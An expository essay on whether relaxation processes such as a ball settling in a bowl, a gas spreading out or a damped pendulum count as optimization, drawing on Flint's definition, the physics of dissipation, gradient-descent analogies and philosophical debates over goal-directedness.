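# Whether balls settling in bowls and gases reaching equilibrium count as optimization

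## The definition in dispute and the terms it uses

A ball released anywhere on the inside of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. A gas released in any corner of an empty box spreads evenly through it. The physics is undisputed, but whether either process counts as optimization is an open question. It arises because some theorists want to define optimization without mentioning minds, purposes or designers, so that one definition covers a computer program, a growing tree and a crew of builders. Their definitions tend to pick out systems that start in many different states and reliably finish in a few. The ball does this, and on some descriptions the gas does too.

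Scientists already use the word "optimization" this way, at least loosely. Stephen Wright, in *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization*, writes that balls come to rest in valleys because they "seek a state of optimal potential energy". He adds that many numerical methods copy the ball by stepping downhill on the surface of the function they minimize. The relevant quantity for the gas is entropy, a measure of disorder defined properly below. *Solving the flow fields in conduits and networks using energy minimization principle* (2014) cites the tendency of physical systems to maximize their entropy as an example of optimization in nature. In each case a quantity ends at an extreme value, which is the main reason anyone would call the ball or the gas an optimizer.

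### Three uses of the word

In mathematics, to optimize is to solve a stated problem. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) describes such a problem as having variables x, an objective function f(x) that scores each choice, and constraints that limit the choices to a feasible set X. The task is to find the x in X with the best score. Someone has to write the problem down first, and whether an answer is right depends on what they wrote.

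Engineers use "optimization" more loosely, to mean improving a thing so that it serves a purpose better. Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization*, which supplies the definition in dispute, gives the example of a nail factory whose owners want more nails for the same cost.

The physical use of "optimization" doesn't require a stated problem or a purpose. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025), a paper about chips that compute by exploiting their own physics, describes physical systems as naturally performing optimization. Its examples are crystals forming and proteins folding as they move towards lower free energy (roughly, the energy available to do work).

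People switch between these uses, and an early thread on the forum LessWrong, *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, shows the confusion this causes. One participant insisted that water flowing downhill is an optimization process in the strict mathematical sense, because it optimizes a function. Another replied that a steady rise in some quantity does not show that anything is optimizing it. A country's output may grow every year without the country optimizing it; the observer has made up an objective to fit the behaviour. A third participant accepted this but pointed out that it also applies to widely accepted cases. Biologists infer fitness from which organisms survive and breed, and economists infer preferences from what people choose. This seems right, and if so, the objection about invented objectives is not enough to distinguish running water from natural selection.

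### Flint's definition

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, even when something disturbs it on the way. A configuration specifies the value, at one moment, of every variable chosen to describe the system. For the ball, these variables might be its position and velocity.

The definition has three parts. The basin of attraction is the larger set of starting points, and the target set is the small set in which the system finishes. The third part is robustness to perturbation, where a perturbation is any change imposed from outside the system while it is evolving.

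Flint's definition requires the target set to be smaller than the basin. Daniel Filan had pointed out that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimizer because it confines the water to a small region. The cap does not qualify under Flint's definition. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the basin and the target set are the same, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to come back.

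Flint's main illustration is a short program that finds the square root of two. It does so by minimizing the function (x² − 2)², which is zero at √2 and positive on either side. The program starts from the guess x = 1, computes the slope of the function there, and takes a small step against the slope:

x → x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the guess moves up to 1.004. The program repeats this update, and the steps shrink as the slope flattens near √2. It stops once the slope is practically zero.

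Suppose somebody overwrites the guess with 3 while the loop is running. The slope at 3 is 84, so the next step lowers the guess to 2.916, later steps lower it further, and the program still arrives at √2, though in a different number of steps. Flint notes that this is unusual for software, since overwriting a central variable in a running web server would likely cause a crash or a wrong answer. The robustness covers only the variable that holds the guess, and a change to the program's own code could stop it from converging.

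Flint gives the basin as every number that the computer can represent, which is too broad. The function has a second minimum at −√2, and a small negative guess ends up there. A guess of exactly zero stays there because the slope is zero. A guess beyond about 22.4 in either direction diverges, because each step overshoots by more than the last. These exceptions don't undermine the definition, since Flint stresses that every basin has a boundary and that a ball placed outside the valley will roll somewhere else or not roll at all.

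A reviewer of Flint's essay argued that the clause about perturbations is redundant. A perturbation that leaves the system inside its basin only gives it a new starting point, and the definition already requires the system to reach the target set from every starting point in the basin. This is correct as long as the perturbation changes nothing except the configuration. The clause does draw attention to the width of the basin, and Flint measures robustness by that width, meaning how many variables one can disturb and how far. The reviewer also observed that mathematicians have long had a name, attractor, for a set of states towards which a system evolves from everything nearby. Flint agrees that the two ideas are very close, but attractors are extremely common, which leads to the dispute over the ball.

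### Why the definition covers whole systems

Flint deliberately avoids the ordinary distinction between an optimizer and the thing it acts on, such as a builder and a house. He imagines a construction crew sealed in a chamber with food, tools, materials and a blueprint. If someone enters at night and knocks down a wall, the crew rebuilds it the next day. The optimizing system is everything in the chamber, including the bricks.

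With the builders, one could still say that the crew optimizes the bricks, but a tree has no such division between the optimizer and the thing being optimized. If a branch is cut off, the tree continues to grow towards its full size, though no one part makes the rest grow. Even the DNA can't be singled out, because it does nothing without the rest of the cell, and the cell depends on the roots and leaves. Flint compares the search for the responsible part to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He also worries that anyone who looks only at the thing being optimized will study an inert fragment and miss the cause of its motion.

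Because of this choice, Flint can't use the easiest argument for excluding the ball, which is that nothing in the bowl does any optimizing. He counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, though a weak one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts instead from an agent's preferences. It ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them, then calculates the fraction that rank at least as high as the actual outcome. The smaller this fraction, the more optimization has taken place. Yudkowsky measures optimization in bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of the fraction's reciprocal, so an outcome in the best 1/1,024 of the possibilities scores 10 bits. A ball has no preferences, although an observer could rank its possible positions by height. But Yudkowsky also requires that no better description make talk of optimization unnecessary. If a coin always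 lands heads, it is enough to say so, and "the ball rolls downhill" seems to be the same kind of description.

### Some physics

Much of the argument depends on what exactly converges when a ball settles. Describing this requires a few terms from mechanics and thermodynamics.

Each point in a system's phase space gives the position and momentum (mass times velocity) of everything in the system. Two numbers are enough to describe a ball rolling back and forth along one line in its bowl, so its phase space is a plane and its history is a curve on that plane. Without friction, the curve would be a closed loop, and the ball would keep passing through the bottom without stopping there. With friction, the curve spirals inward to a single point, which represents the ball at rest at the bottom.

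Friction causes dissipation, the conversion of ordered energy, such as the ball's motion, into heat spread over a great many particles. The bowl, the ball and the air become very slightly warmer. *Physics Successfully Implements Lagrange Multiplier Optimization* (2020) treats dissipation as useful to engineers, because continuously dissipating power helps a machine contract its phase space towards a solution.

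The two numbers leave out nearly everything about the ball, which consists of a vast number of atoms. A system's microstate is the exact state of every particle in it. Nobody can measure that for a ball or a box of gas, so physicists work with macrostates, coarse descriptions such as a pressure or a temperature profile, each of which fits many microstates. The entropy of a macrostate is the logarithm of the number of microstates that fit it.

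Suppose each of ten gas molecules can be in either the left or the right half of a box, which gives 1,024 arrangements. Only one of them has every molecule on the left, while 252 have five on each side. The entropy, taken as the base-2 logarithm of the number of arrangements, is 0 for the first macrostate and about 8 for the second. With as many molecules as a real box holds, the imbalance is so large that a gas that starts in a corner will, for all practical purposes, always spread out and stay spread out. Its macrostate then no longer changes, and the gas is in equilibrium. A physical system's unaided return to equilibrium is called relaxation, and both the spreading of the gas and the settling of the ball are examples.

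Reversibility poses a problem for every definition based on convergence. Daniel C explains in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) that the basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different microstates can never evolve into the same one. The set of possible microstates therefore cannot shrink in an isolated system, which exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings (Flint's word is "closed"). Only part of the system can narrow down, and something else has to absorb the difference, for instance as waste heat. When the ball comes to rest, its position and velocity have converged, but the atoms of the ball, the bowl and the air still differ according to where it began. Whether a system converges thus depends on the variables chosen to describe it.

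### The charge that the definition admits too much

If the ball counts as an optimizer, almost anything that settles down seems to count too, including a metal bar whose temperature evens out. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents because it expects the danger of powerful AI to come from strong optimization, discusses this objection in *Defining optimization*. Most people are interested in optimization because it is in some way unusual or impressive, and a simple system with an attractor is neither. The same page mentions a more extreme worry, that one could declare whatever a system happened to do to have been its target all along. Dovetail does not consider this a serious threat, but it expects a good definition to deal with it.

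One response to the objection is to add a condition that the ball fails. The participant in the LessWrong thread who defended the biologists and economists still did not consider running water an optimization process, because it lacks what he called retargetability, the property of being easy to give a different goal without changing the mechanism. Flint prefers to treat optimization as a matter of degree, so the ball counts but falls near the bottom of the scale. Another option is to exclude systems that converge only by dissipating energy, but living things also dissipate energy, so this condition might exclude them too.

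Dovetail accepts that attractors are optimizers rather than trying to repair the definition. It calls attractors boring and looks for the interesting cases among agents. Dovetail's *Optimization* distinguishes agents from a ball rolling into a valley by saying that agents are "trying" to bring about the change.

None of these answers is generally accepted, and according to *Defining optimization*, there is currently no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. That is one group's judgement, and Alex Altair warns in *About this wiki* that what he writes there about optimization is opinion, in a field where researchers agree on very little. New definitions keep appearing. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer as a mathematical map that takes an amount of optimizing power, a function that scores states of the world, and an initial probability distribution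 over those states, and returns a new distribution. The expected score of the new distribution must never fall as the power increases, and must approach the best attainable score as the power grows without limit. The map must work for any scoring function. A bowl of fixed shape has only one, the height of the ball, so the ball and its bowl would not be an optimizer under this definition.

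## A ball settling in a bowl

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint considers a ball in a small valley instead of a bowl and concludes that the ball and valley together form an optimizing system. The basin of attraction contains every configuration with the ball somewhere in the valley, and the target set contains those with the ball at the bottom. If someone moves or flicks the ball on its way down, it takes a different route to the bottom. If the valley has several hollows, a flick may change which one the ball ends in, but Flint includes all of them in the target set, so this doesn't count as a failure.

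The system is robust only to changes in the ball's position and velocity. Flint points out that there are many other ways to disturb it, such as turning the ball into a cube, which would no longer roll to the bottom. This change is unlikely, but it shows that the convergence depends on properties, such as roundness, that a list of positions leaves out.

Flint describes the basin as a set of places, but velocity matters too, since a ball that starts fast enough flies out of the bowl. If the rim is 10 cm above the bottom, a ball at the bottom needs about 1.4 metres per second to reach it (ignoring friction and spin). A slower ball stays in the bowl. The basin is therefore a region of phase space, which includes both position and velocity.

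### Why the ball comes to rest

Let x be the ball's distance from the lowest point, x′ its velocity and x″ its acceleration. Close to the bottom, almost any smooth bowl is nearly a parabola, so the slope grows in proportion to x, and so does the force that pushes the ball back. Write this force as −kx. If the bottom of the bowl curves like a sphere of radius R, then k = mg/R, where m is the ball's mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose also that friction acts like the drag of a thick fluid and exerts a force −cx′, in proportion to the velocity. Newton's second law sets mass times acceleration equal to the total force:

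m x″ = −k x − c x′, or m x″ + c x′ + k x = 0

The ball's energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is the velocity x′. Its rate of change is v(mx″ + kx), and by the equation of motion the bracket equals −cv. So

dE/dt = −c v²

The energy falls whenever the ball is moving. The ball stops for an instant at the top of each swing, but the slope sets it moving again. It can stay still only at the bottom. The same argument holds for bowls that aren't parabolic, because the ball still loses energy at the rate cv² if the true height of the bowl replaces ½kx². A ball with too little energy to reach the rim must therefore come to rest in some hollow, except in the rare case where its starting conditions leave it balanced on a ridge.

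Real rolling resistance is closer to a constant force than to fluid drag, and a constant force can hold the ball on a slight slope. If the resistance is a thousandth of the ball's weight and R is 20 cm, the ball may stop as far as 0.2 mm from the lowest point. The target set is then a small patch instead of a point, which Flint's definition allows.

Without friction, c is zero and the ball's energy never changes, so it goes round the same closed loop in phase space forever, about once every 0.9 seconds if R is 20 cm. A flick moves it to a wider or narrower loop, where it stays. The ball is only sure to stay within the set of states that have its current energy, so it has no smaller target set to approach. If the target is "somewhere in the bowl", the ball is already there at the start, and the case fails for the same reason as the bottle cap.

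Flint excludes a satellite in orbit for a similar reason, since a nudged satellite has no tendency to return to its old orbit. Later in the essay he gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into and stays in, but this seems to be an oversight. The frictionless ball follows closed loops, but they aren't limit cycles, because a ball on a neighbouring loop never gets any closer to them.

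### How much friction narrows the possibilities

Consider a great many possible starts for the ball, which together fill some area of phase space, with position along one axis and momentum along the other. Over a very short time dt, three things happen to that area. The ball's motion shifts each state sideways by an amount that depends only on its momentum, which slants the area without changing its size. The slope of the bowl shifts each state up or down by an amount that depends only on its position, which also preserves the size. Friction multiplies every momentum by 1 − (c/m)dt, and this squeezes the area by the same factor. Over a longer time t, the squeezes compound:

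area at time t = starting area × exp(−ct/m)

If c/m is 0.5 per second, the exponent after a minute is −30, and the area has shrunk by a factor of about 10¹³. Taking the base-2 logarithm of that factor gives a reduction of about 43 bits. A ball that started 10 cm from the centre would then be swinging within about 30 nanometres of it.

The bowl's shape does not appear in the formula, so the area shrinks just as fast when the ball is on a level tray with the same drag. But on the tray, all the shrinkage is in velocity, so two balls that start at rest 5 cm apart stay 5 cm apart. In the bowl, the slope lets friction remove differences in position too. The convergence requires both friction and the slope, which supports Flint's advice to consider the whole system.

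Heat limits the narrowing. Collisions with air molecules and vibrations in the bowl keep the ball jiggling with an energy of roughly k_B T (Boltzmann's constant times temperature), which is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. A 10 g ball that drops 10 cm starts with about 0.01 joules. The area inside the ball's loop is proportional to its energy, at least near the bottom, so the area shrinks by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁸, or 61 bits. The ball reaches this limit in about 85 seconds.

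The surroundings gain far more entropy than the ball's two variables lose. The 0.01 joules end up as heat, and dividing this energy by k_B T ln 2 gives about 3 × 10¹⁸ bits. (Whether a system that converges in this way should count at all is a separate dispute, over exclusions based on dissipation.)

Holanda and Cunha (2026), in *Backpropagation as Dirac-bracket dynamics of dissipative training*, account for the lost energy differently. The equations of energy-conserving mechanics do not include friction, so Holanda and Cunha add a fictitious second copy of the moving particle, which absorbs the energy that the first one loses. The second copy has negative friction, and any small difference between the two copies grows. Because the doubled system obeys the laws of energy-conserving mechanics, its total phase-space volume stays constant, and expansion in some directions offsets contraction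 in others.

### The same equation in a computer

Holanda and Cunha's subject is the training of neural networks, in which a program adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss, a score of how badly the model performs. They replace the ball's position with the list of parameters and the height of the bowl with the loss L. Written with the letters used above, their equation is

m x″ + c x′ + ∇L(x) = 0

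where ∇L is the slope of the loss in every direction. For the parabolic bowl ∇L is kx, which gives back the equation of the ball.

When damping is heavy, the first term hardly matters. As *Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems* (2025) explains, the velocity settles almost at once to the value at which drag balances the slope. *Gradient flows and proximal splitting methods* (2019) reaches the same limit by letting the mass go to zero, because strong friction leaves a very light particle with negligible acceleration. What remains is

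x′ = −(1/c) ∇L(x)

This is gradient flow, the continuous form of gradient descent. A computer approximates the continuous motion in time steps of length h, subtracting (h/c)∇L from x at each step. Flint's program for the square root of two does this with h/c = 0.001, on a track whose height at x is (x² − 2)².

*Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (2022) compares the heavily damped ball to a particle in honey. The ball with c/m = 0.5 per second is far more lightly damped. In a bowl with R = 20 cm, it would settle without swinging back and forth only if c/m exceeded 14 per second, 28 times its actual value.

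Suppose the fluid is so thick that c/m is 1,000 per second. The formula for the area then gives a loss of roughly 87,000 bits in a minute (ignoring the limit set by heat), compared with 43 for the lightly damped ball. But a ball that starts 10 cm from the centre moves so slowly that it is still about 5 mm away after a minute. Almost all of the 87,000 bits come from the velocity, which the fluid reduces nearly to zero at once. The shrinkage in phase space is therefore a poor measure of progress towards the bottom, and anyone who scores the ball's optimization in bits has to say which variables the score includes.

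With lighter damping the ball's inertia matters, and the same equation leads to a different algorithm. Replacing the acceleration and the velocity with differences between successive steps gives

x[n+1] = x[n] + β(x[n] − x[n−1]) − α∇L(x[n])

with α = h²/m and β = 1 − hc/m. This is the heavy-ball method, which Boris Polyak published in 1964. Each step repeats a fraction β of the previous one and adds a push downhill. For the ball with c/m = 0.5 and steps of a hundredth of a second, β is 0.995. With no friction β is exactly 1, and the simulated ball keeps circulating just as the real one would. When hc/m = 1, β is zero and the method reduces to gradient descent.

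*Natural gradient descent with momentum* (2026) explains that with inertia, the parameters can coast across flat regions and out of some local minima, because the slope drives their acceleration rather than their velocity. Damping reduces the oscillations. *Geometric Methods* reports a test that kept the step size fixed and varied only the damping, in which the lightly damped version was much faster. *Optimization with Momentum* (2020) describes momentum algorithms as a mass on a spring with a damper.

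The heavy-ball method treats the ball as a point. *Navigating loss manifolds via rigid body dynamics* (Belgoumri, Hacid and colleagues, 2025; later an ICLR 2026 conference paper) introduced the Rolling Ball Optimizer, which uses the ball's size and leaves out inertia. Each step moves the ball's centre in the direction of steepest descent, then finds the point of the surface nearest to the new centre and rests the ball there. A large ball cannot enter a narrow pit, so it responds only to the broad shape of the landscape.

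To test this, Belgoumri and colleagues added 1,000 randomly placed dips to a two-dimensional bowl. After 300 steps, ordinary gradient descent was stuck in a local dip, and so were rolling balls with a radius of 3 or less. Balls with a radius of 4 or more crossed the dips and reached the main basin, but their movement looked chaotic, and the team suggests that a smaller radius is probably needed to settle at the end. The test was small because the method is slow. Finding the nearest point of the surface is itself an optimization problem, which took up to 100 smaller steps each time. A real ball needs no such calculation, because contact with the surface holds it in place. Its target set also depends on its size, since a marble rolls over scratches that would stop a grain of sand.

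### What a shared equation proves

The equation makes it awkward to count gradient descent as optimization but not the ball's settling. A heavily damped ball follows the same path as gradient descent's guess, so if that path is what makes gradient descent optimization, the ball's settling is optimization too.

But *Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems* traces the heavy-ball method to the analogy with a ball moving under friction, so the resemblance is not independent evidence that the ball is optimizing. Nor does a simulated system generally share the simulation's purpose. A weather model may follow the equations of the atmosphere closely and be used for forecasting, but that doesn't mean the atmosphere forecasts. Similarly, a programmer simulates the ball to find the minimum, but a real ball can settle without anyone wanting anything from it.

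Flint wanted a definition of optimization that can be applied by physically examining a system. Purpose is the natural criterion, but it doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose a potter makes a bowl to collect marbles at its centre, and a river wears an identical hollow into a rock. A marble moves the same way in both, so if only the potter's bowl optimizes, no physical examination can reveal the difference.

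Optimization in the mathematical sense doesn't require a gradual descent either. To minimize ½kx², a program can set the slope kx equal to zero and solve for x, without any intermediate guesses. So the gradual path that the ball shares with gradient descent cannot be what makes gradient descent a way of solving optimization problems, even if it is what makes a program running gradient descent an optimizing system in Flint's sense.

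In *The ground of optimization*, Flint insists on describing a computer that runs gradient descent by the arrangement of its atoms, not by the value of its current guess, so the paper's argument does not rest on the equation that the guess shares with the ball. The basin then consists of all the arrangements in which a working computer is running the algorithm. The equation describes one number in the computer's memory, but the circuits that store and update this number behave quite differently from a ball. Someone could also load another function into the same computer and have it find a different minimum, whereas the ball can only follow the bowl it is in. The shared equation links two chosen variables, the ball's position and the program's guess, and it settles the question only for people who think optimization consists entirely of how such variables behave.

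### Whether robustness adds anything

Vanessa Kosoy called Flint's clause about perturbations redundant in a review that won a prize in LessWrong's *2020 Review*. In her view, a perturbation inside the basin only gives the system a new starting point.

The damped ball supports her claim. A flick changes the ball's position or velocity, but if the ball still has too little energy to clear the rim, the argument from falling energy applies again.

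This reasoning assumes that the disturbance ends. A steady sideways push equal to a hundredth of the ball's weight moves its resting place by 2 mm when R is 20 cm, and the ball stays there for as long as the push lasts. *Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems* models persistent disturbances of gradient methods as random noise, and under such noise a ball keeps moving around near the bottom instead of settling. The effect is small in a steep bowl, but convergence from every starting point does not guarantee robustness to a disturbance that continues. For example, in a wide dish whose sides rise without limit but ever more gently, the ball returns from any distance in still air, but in a steady breeze there is a distance beyond which the slope is too gentle to bring it back.

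Changes to the bowl are a harder test. Tilting it by one degree moves its lowest point by about 3.5 mm, while pouring in oil changes c but leaves the lowest point where it was. Someone could also press in a deep dent or drill a hole. None of these changes has to affect the ball's position or velocity at the moment it happens. If a configuration consists only of those two numbers, each change alters the law by which the ball moves, and convergence from every position and velocity in the old bowl does not establish what will happen in the new one. On this description, the clause adds a further requirement, which the ball meets when oil is poured in but fails when a hole is drilled.

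Kosoy can reply that the configuration should include the bowl, and Flint does define the system as the valley plus the ball. A dent then changes the configuration, so her argument applies again. The resting states now form a surface in a larger space, with at least one resting point for every shape of bowl. The system returns to this surface after a disturbance, but nothing moves it along the surface to restore the bowl's old shape. Flint said he did not know whether dynamical systems theory covers attractors that work only along some dimensions, and Kosoy answered that this is completely standard.

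Her reply succeeds, but it makes the answer depend on the choice of target set. If the target is "the ball at the lowest point, wherever that is", the ball still reaches it after the bowl is tilted. If the target is a spot that someone marked on the bottom beforehand, the tilted bowl lies outside the basin, because the ball will stop 3.5 mm from the mark. Nothing in the ball or the bowl levels a tilted bowl or fills in a dent, whereas Flint's builders put back a wall that an intruder knocks down.

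## A pendulum coming to rest, and the search for a condition that excludes it

Decades before Flint wrote his definition, philosophers ran into the same problem with theirs. They were trying to define a goal-directed system by its behaviour alone, so that one definition would cover both animals and machines. Most people would call a woodpecker hunting for grubs goal-directed, but not a pendulum swinging to a stop, yet the philosophers' definitions included both.

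### From gun predictors to Nagel

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which a system uses its distance from a goal to correct its behaviour. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) applied this idea to both animals and machines.

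They call behaviour purposeful when an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A torpedo that homes in on a ship qualifies. A clock doesn't, because its movement has no final condition. A gun doesn't qualify either, because someone can also fire it at random.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also require purposeful behaviour to be active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy. This already excludes the pendulum, because all the energy of its swing comes from the gust of wind that set it moving. But they classify a bird's soaring as passive too, since the bird only steers while the air lifts it. A vulture gliding down to a carcass would then have no purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener don't seem to have kept to the rule. A compass needle has no more energy of its own than a pendulum,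 but Tugby notes in *Teleology* (2024) that in 1950 they appeared happy to count a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed.

Gerd Sommerhoff (1950), R. B. Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1961 and 1977) relied instead on plasticity and persistence, two features of behaviour that don't depend on where the energy comes from. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach its goal state from different starting points or by different paths. Behaviour is persistent if the system compensates, within limits, for internal or external changes that would otherwise keep it from the goal.

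Nagel's main example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. If the animal drinks, its kidneys remove water faster, and if it sweats, its muscles release more water into the blood. Nagel generalized this by describing each part of a system with a variable. Suppose the system is in its goal state and one variable changes by enough to take the system out of that state if nothing else changed. The system is goal-directed if changes in the other parts then keep it in the goal state or bring it back.

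This is close to Flint's definition. Plasticity corresponds to a broad basin of attraction, and persistence to robustness against perturbations. The main difference is that Flint's target set doesn't have to be anyone's goal.

### The equilibrium problem

By these definitions, a marble settling in a bowl is both plastic and persistent, and so is a damped pendulum settling in gusty wind. In *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), Bedau called the difficulty of finding a condition that excludes such systems the "equilibrium problem". Excluding everything that tends towards an equilibrium doesn't solve it, because that would also exclude the regulation of water in the blood.

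Bedau also includes a frictionless pendulum, whose equilibrium is a steady swing. This example is weaker, because a push permanently changes the swing, and Flint's definition excludes it along with the frictionless ball. The damped pendulum, however, is a problem for both definitions. Near its lowest point, it obeys the same equation as the ball in its bowl, with the length of the string in place of the bowl's radius.

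In his 1977 lectures, Nagel admitted that plasticity and persistence occur in nearly every process that restores an equilibrium. Without some further condition, he wrote, the concept of goal-directedness "would not be differentiating, and would therefore be superfluous".

Bedau objects to accepting this result and saying that marbles and pendulums have goals, because doing so contradicts common sense and gives the wrong goals to faulty systems. For example, a thermostat set to 20 °C might have a bent part that makes it hold the room at 26 °C. The room returns to 26 °C after every disturbance, so the definition makes 26 °C the goal, but the owner would say that the thermostat is failing to reach 20 °C.

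Another possible condition is that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. Bedau rejects this because goals would then depend on the existence of humans, and because undiscovered species have goals that nobody takes an interest in. It also seems wrong that someone could give a marble a goal just by caring where it stops.

### Six conditions that fail

That leaves adding a condition. Pendulums and marbles seem too simple to have goals, and Nagel, following Sommerhoff, tried to make this idea precise. He required that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent, meaning that at any moment the value of one is compatible, within limits, with any value of the others. He didn't say clearly which variables he meant, so Bedau works through the possible readings and then some alternatives.

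Bedau grants that requiring at least two independent variables of any kind would exclude an ideal pendulum, which is governed only by gravity. But his "rubber pendulum", whose bob hangs from a rubber band, would meet the condition because the band's length changes with air temperature, which is independent of gravity. So would a pendulum hanging from a drifting balloon, because air pressure controls the balloon's height and gravity weakens with height. The change is tiny (gravity is only about 0.3% weaker at 10 km), but the condition sets no minimum size for an effect. Most real pendulums have some such complication, and so does a marble in a bowl floating on a pond.

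The condition may be even weaker than Bedau acknowledges. A pendulum can pass through any point of its arc at many different speeds, so its position and velocity are independent in Nagel's sense. If they count as governing variables, even the ideal pendulum meets the condition.

The deciding condition may be the number of independent forces that restore the goal state. The kidneys and the muscles provide two, whereas the rubber and balloon pendulums have only gravity. Bedau responds with the example of a steel bob that swings above a magnet. Gravity and magnetism are independent, and both pull the bob back to its lowest point, yet adding a magnet hardly gives a pendulum a goal. For small swings, the two pulls add together, and the bob moves like an ordinary pendulum with a shorter string.

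One could try to exclude the pendulum by requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated, on the grounds that gravity and magnetism don't work together. But this would also exclude the regulation of blood water, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond directly only to the concentration of water, not to each other. If their shared response to the concentration counts as coordination, then gravity and the magnet are coordinated too, since both pulls depend on the position of the bob. Bedau adds that certain complex equilibrium systems without goals would meet the requirement anyway.

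Nagel may instead have meant that the forces that disturb the system must be independent of those that restore it. This condition excludes every pendulum discussed so far, because the bob's displacement determines the restoring force. But it also excludes most goal-directed systems. Persistence requires larger corrections for larger disturbances, so the two can't be independent in any system that works properly. Andrew Woodfield made this criticism in 1976.

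Nagel replied by revising the condition to require that the disturbing and restoring forces be independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine using two weighted arms that spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. If someone disconnects the governor, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed, because only the structure of the machine connects the two, not any known law of nature.

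According to Bedau, this applies to the marble as well. The bowl is as much a piece of structure as the governor's linkage. Gravity alone doesn't return a marble to any particular spot, and shattering the bowl removes the balance between disturbance and correction.

Nagel could answer that an unhitched governor still has arms that can spread and an engine that can speed up, while a shattered bowl leaves no restoring force that could vary independently of anything. But this difference disappears if the ball instead sits on a level tray, attached to a fixed post by a spring. For motion along one line, with suitable friction, it can obey exactly the same equation as the ball in the bowl. If someone unhooks the spring, any stretch of the spring is compatible with any position of the ball. The ball on its spring therefore meets Nagel's revised condition as well as the governor does, yet it seems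 no more goal-directed than the ball in the bowl.

The phrase "no known law" also has the odd effect of making goal-directedness depend on current knowledge. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, reports that Nagel accepted this dependence as an honest admission about the state of science. A system could therefore lose its goal when physicists discover a new law. Nagel had described something like this in 1961, noting that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. He concluded that it was at least an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis.

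The last condition Bedau considers comes from Robert Van Gulick, who required that the causal connection between disturbance and correction not be simple and direct. This excludes the marble, but a system can meet the condition just by being needlessly complicated. Bedau imagines a pendulum with a rubber band, a balloon and an electromagnet, hung from the bob of another pendulum inside a chamber free of gravity. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature in the chamber and thus the length of the band. The causal connections in this apparatus are neither simple nor direct, but it still has no goal.

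These six failures don't prove that a seventh condition would fail. Bedau cites another of his papers for a general argument against all conditions of this kind. The last counterexample is probably the weakest, because the traffic on the bridge changes the band's length regardless of where the bob is, so none of the added machinery helps to correct a disturbance. A defender could require that the indirect part of the connection do the correcting.

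### Feedback and the equation of the ball

This requirement returns to the 1943 idea of negative feedback. Tugby describes a feedback system as having something like a sensor and a causal loop from the system's output to its later input. For example, a thermostat controls the temperature, which in turn controls the thermostat. Tugby thinks that this condition fits well with Nagel's independence condition, and that pendulums and balls in bowls clearly aren't feedback mechanisms.

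A system's motion alone doesn't show whether a controller is driving it. Suppose a motor drives a cart along a level track, a sensor measures the cart's distance x from a mark, and a controller sets the motor's force to −kx − cx′. This is a standard example of negative feedback. If nothing else pushes the cart, it obeys the same equation as the ball near the bottom of its bowl, so an observer who saw only their positions over time could not tell them apart.

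The cart and the ball in the bowl differ in their internal mechanism. The cart's sensor produces a signal separate from the force, so someone can cut the wire between them while the motor keeps running. The signal also needs very little energy, because a battery supplies the push. In the bowl, there is no such link to cut between the ball's displacement and the force on it. The ball on a spring fails the test too, even though it met Nagel's revised condition, because the stretch that reflects the ball's displacement also pulls it back.

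Feedback in this sense excludes the ball, and it fits Flint's wish for a definition that people can apply by physical examination, since an engineer can check for sensors and signals. But requiring feedback means giving up the attempt to define goals by behaviour alone, and it may exclude too much. Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that a frog strikes at a fly too fast to correct the movement by sight. They classify such strikes as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they also suggest that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time. The frog sees the fly before it strikes, so the strike would count under a looser definition of feedback, but a system that receives a signal only at the start can't compensate for what happens afterwards.

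### Whether the behaviour must be good for something

Bedau rejects all such conditions and thinks the relevant difference is value. The woodpecker's search benefits the woodpecker, and the governor benefits the people who use the engine, but a marble can settle in a bowl without benefiting anyone or anything.

To test this, he adds value to a marble and its bowl in two ways. In one case, they form an organ inside an imaginary animal, which keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. In the other, people put the bowl on a surface and watch the marble to find out how stable the surface is. The marble now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system, either the animal's sense of balance or the person making the measurement, but its motion obeys the same laws as before.

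One objection is that Bedau's examples add complexity as well as value, because they put the marble inside an animal or in a person's hands. Bedau replies that complex surroundings aren't enough to produce a goal. A solar system with many planets, moons and rings may contain a simple equilibrium system, yet neither the solar system nor the simple system within it has to have a goal. This shows that complexity alone doesn't produce goals, but it doesn't show that value does. The animal and the person had goals before they had the marble, so the marble may share in goals that something other than value explains.

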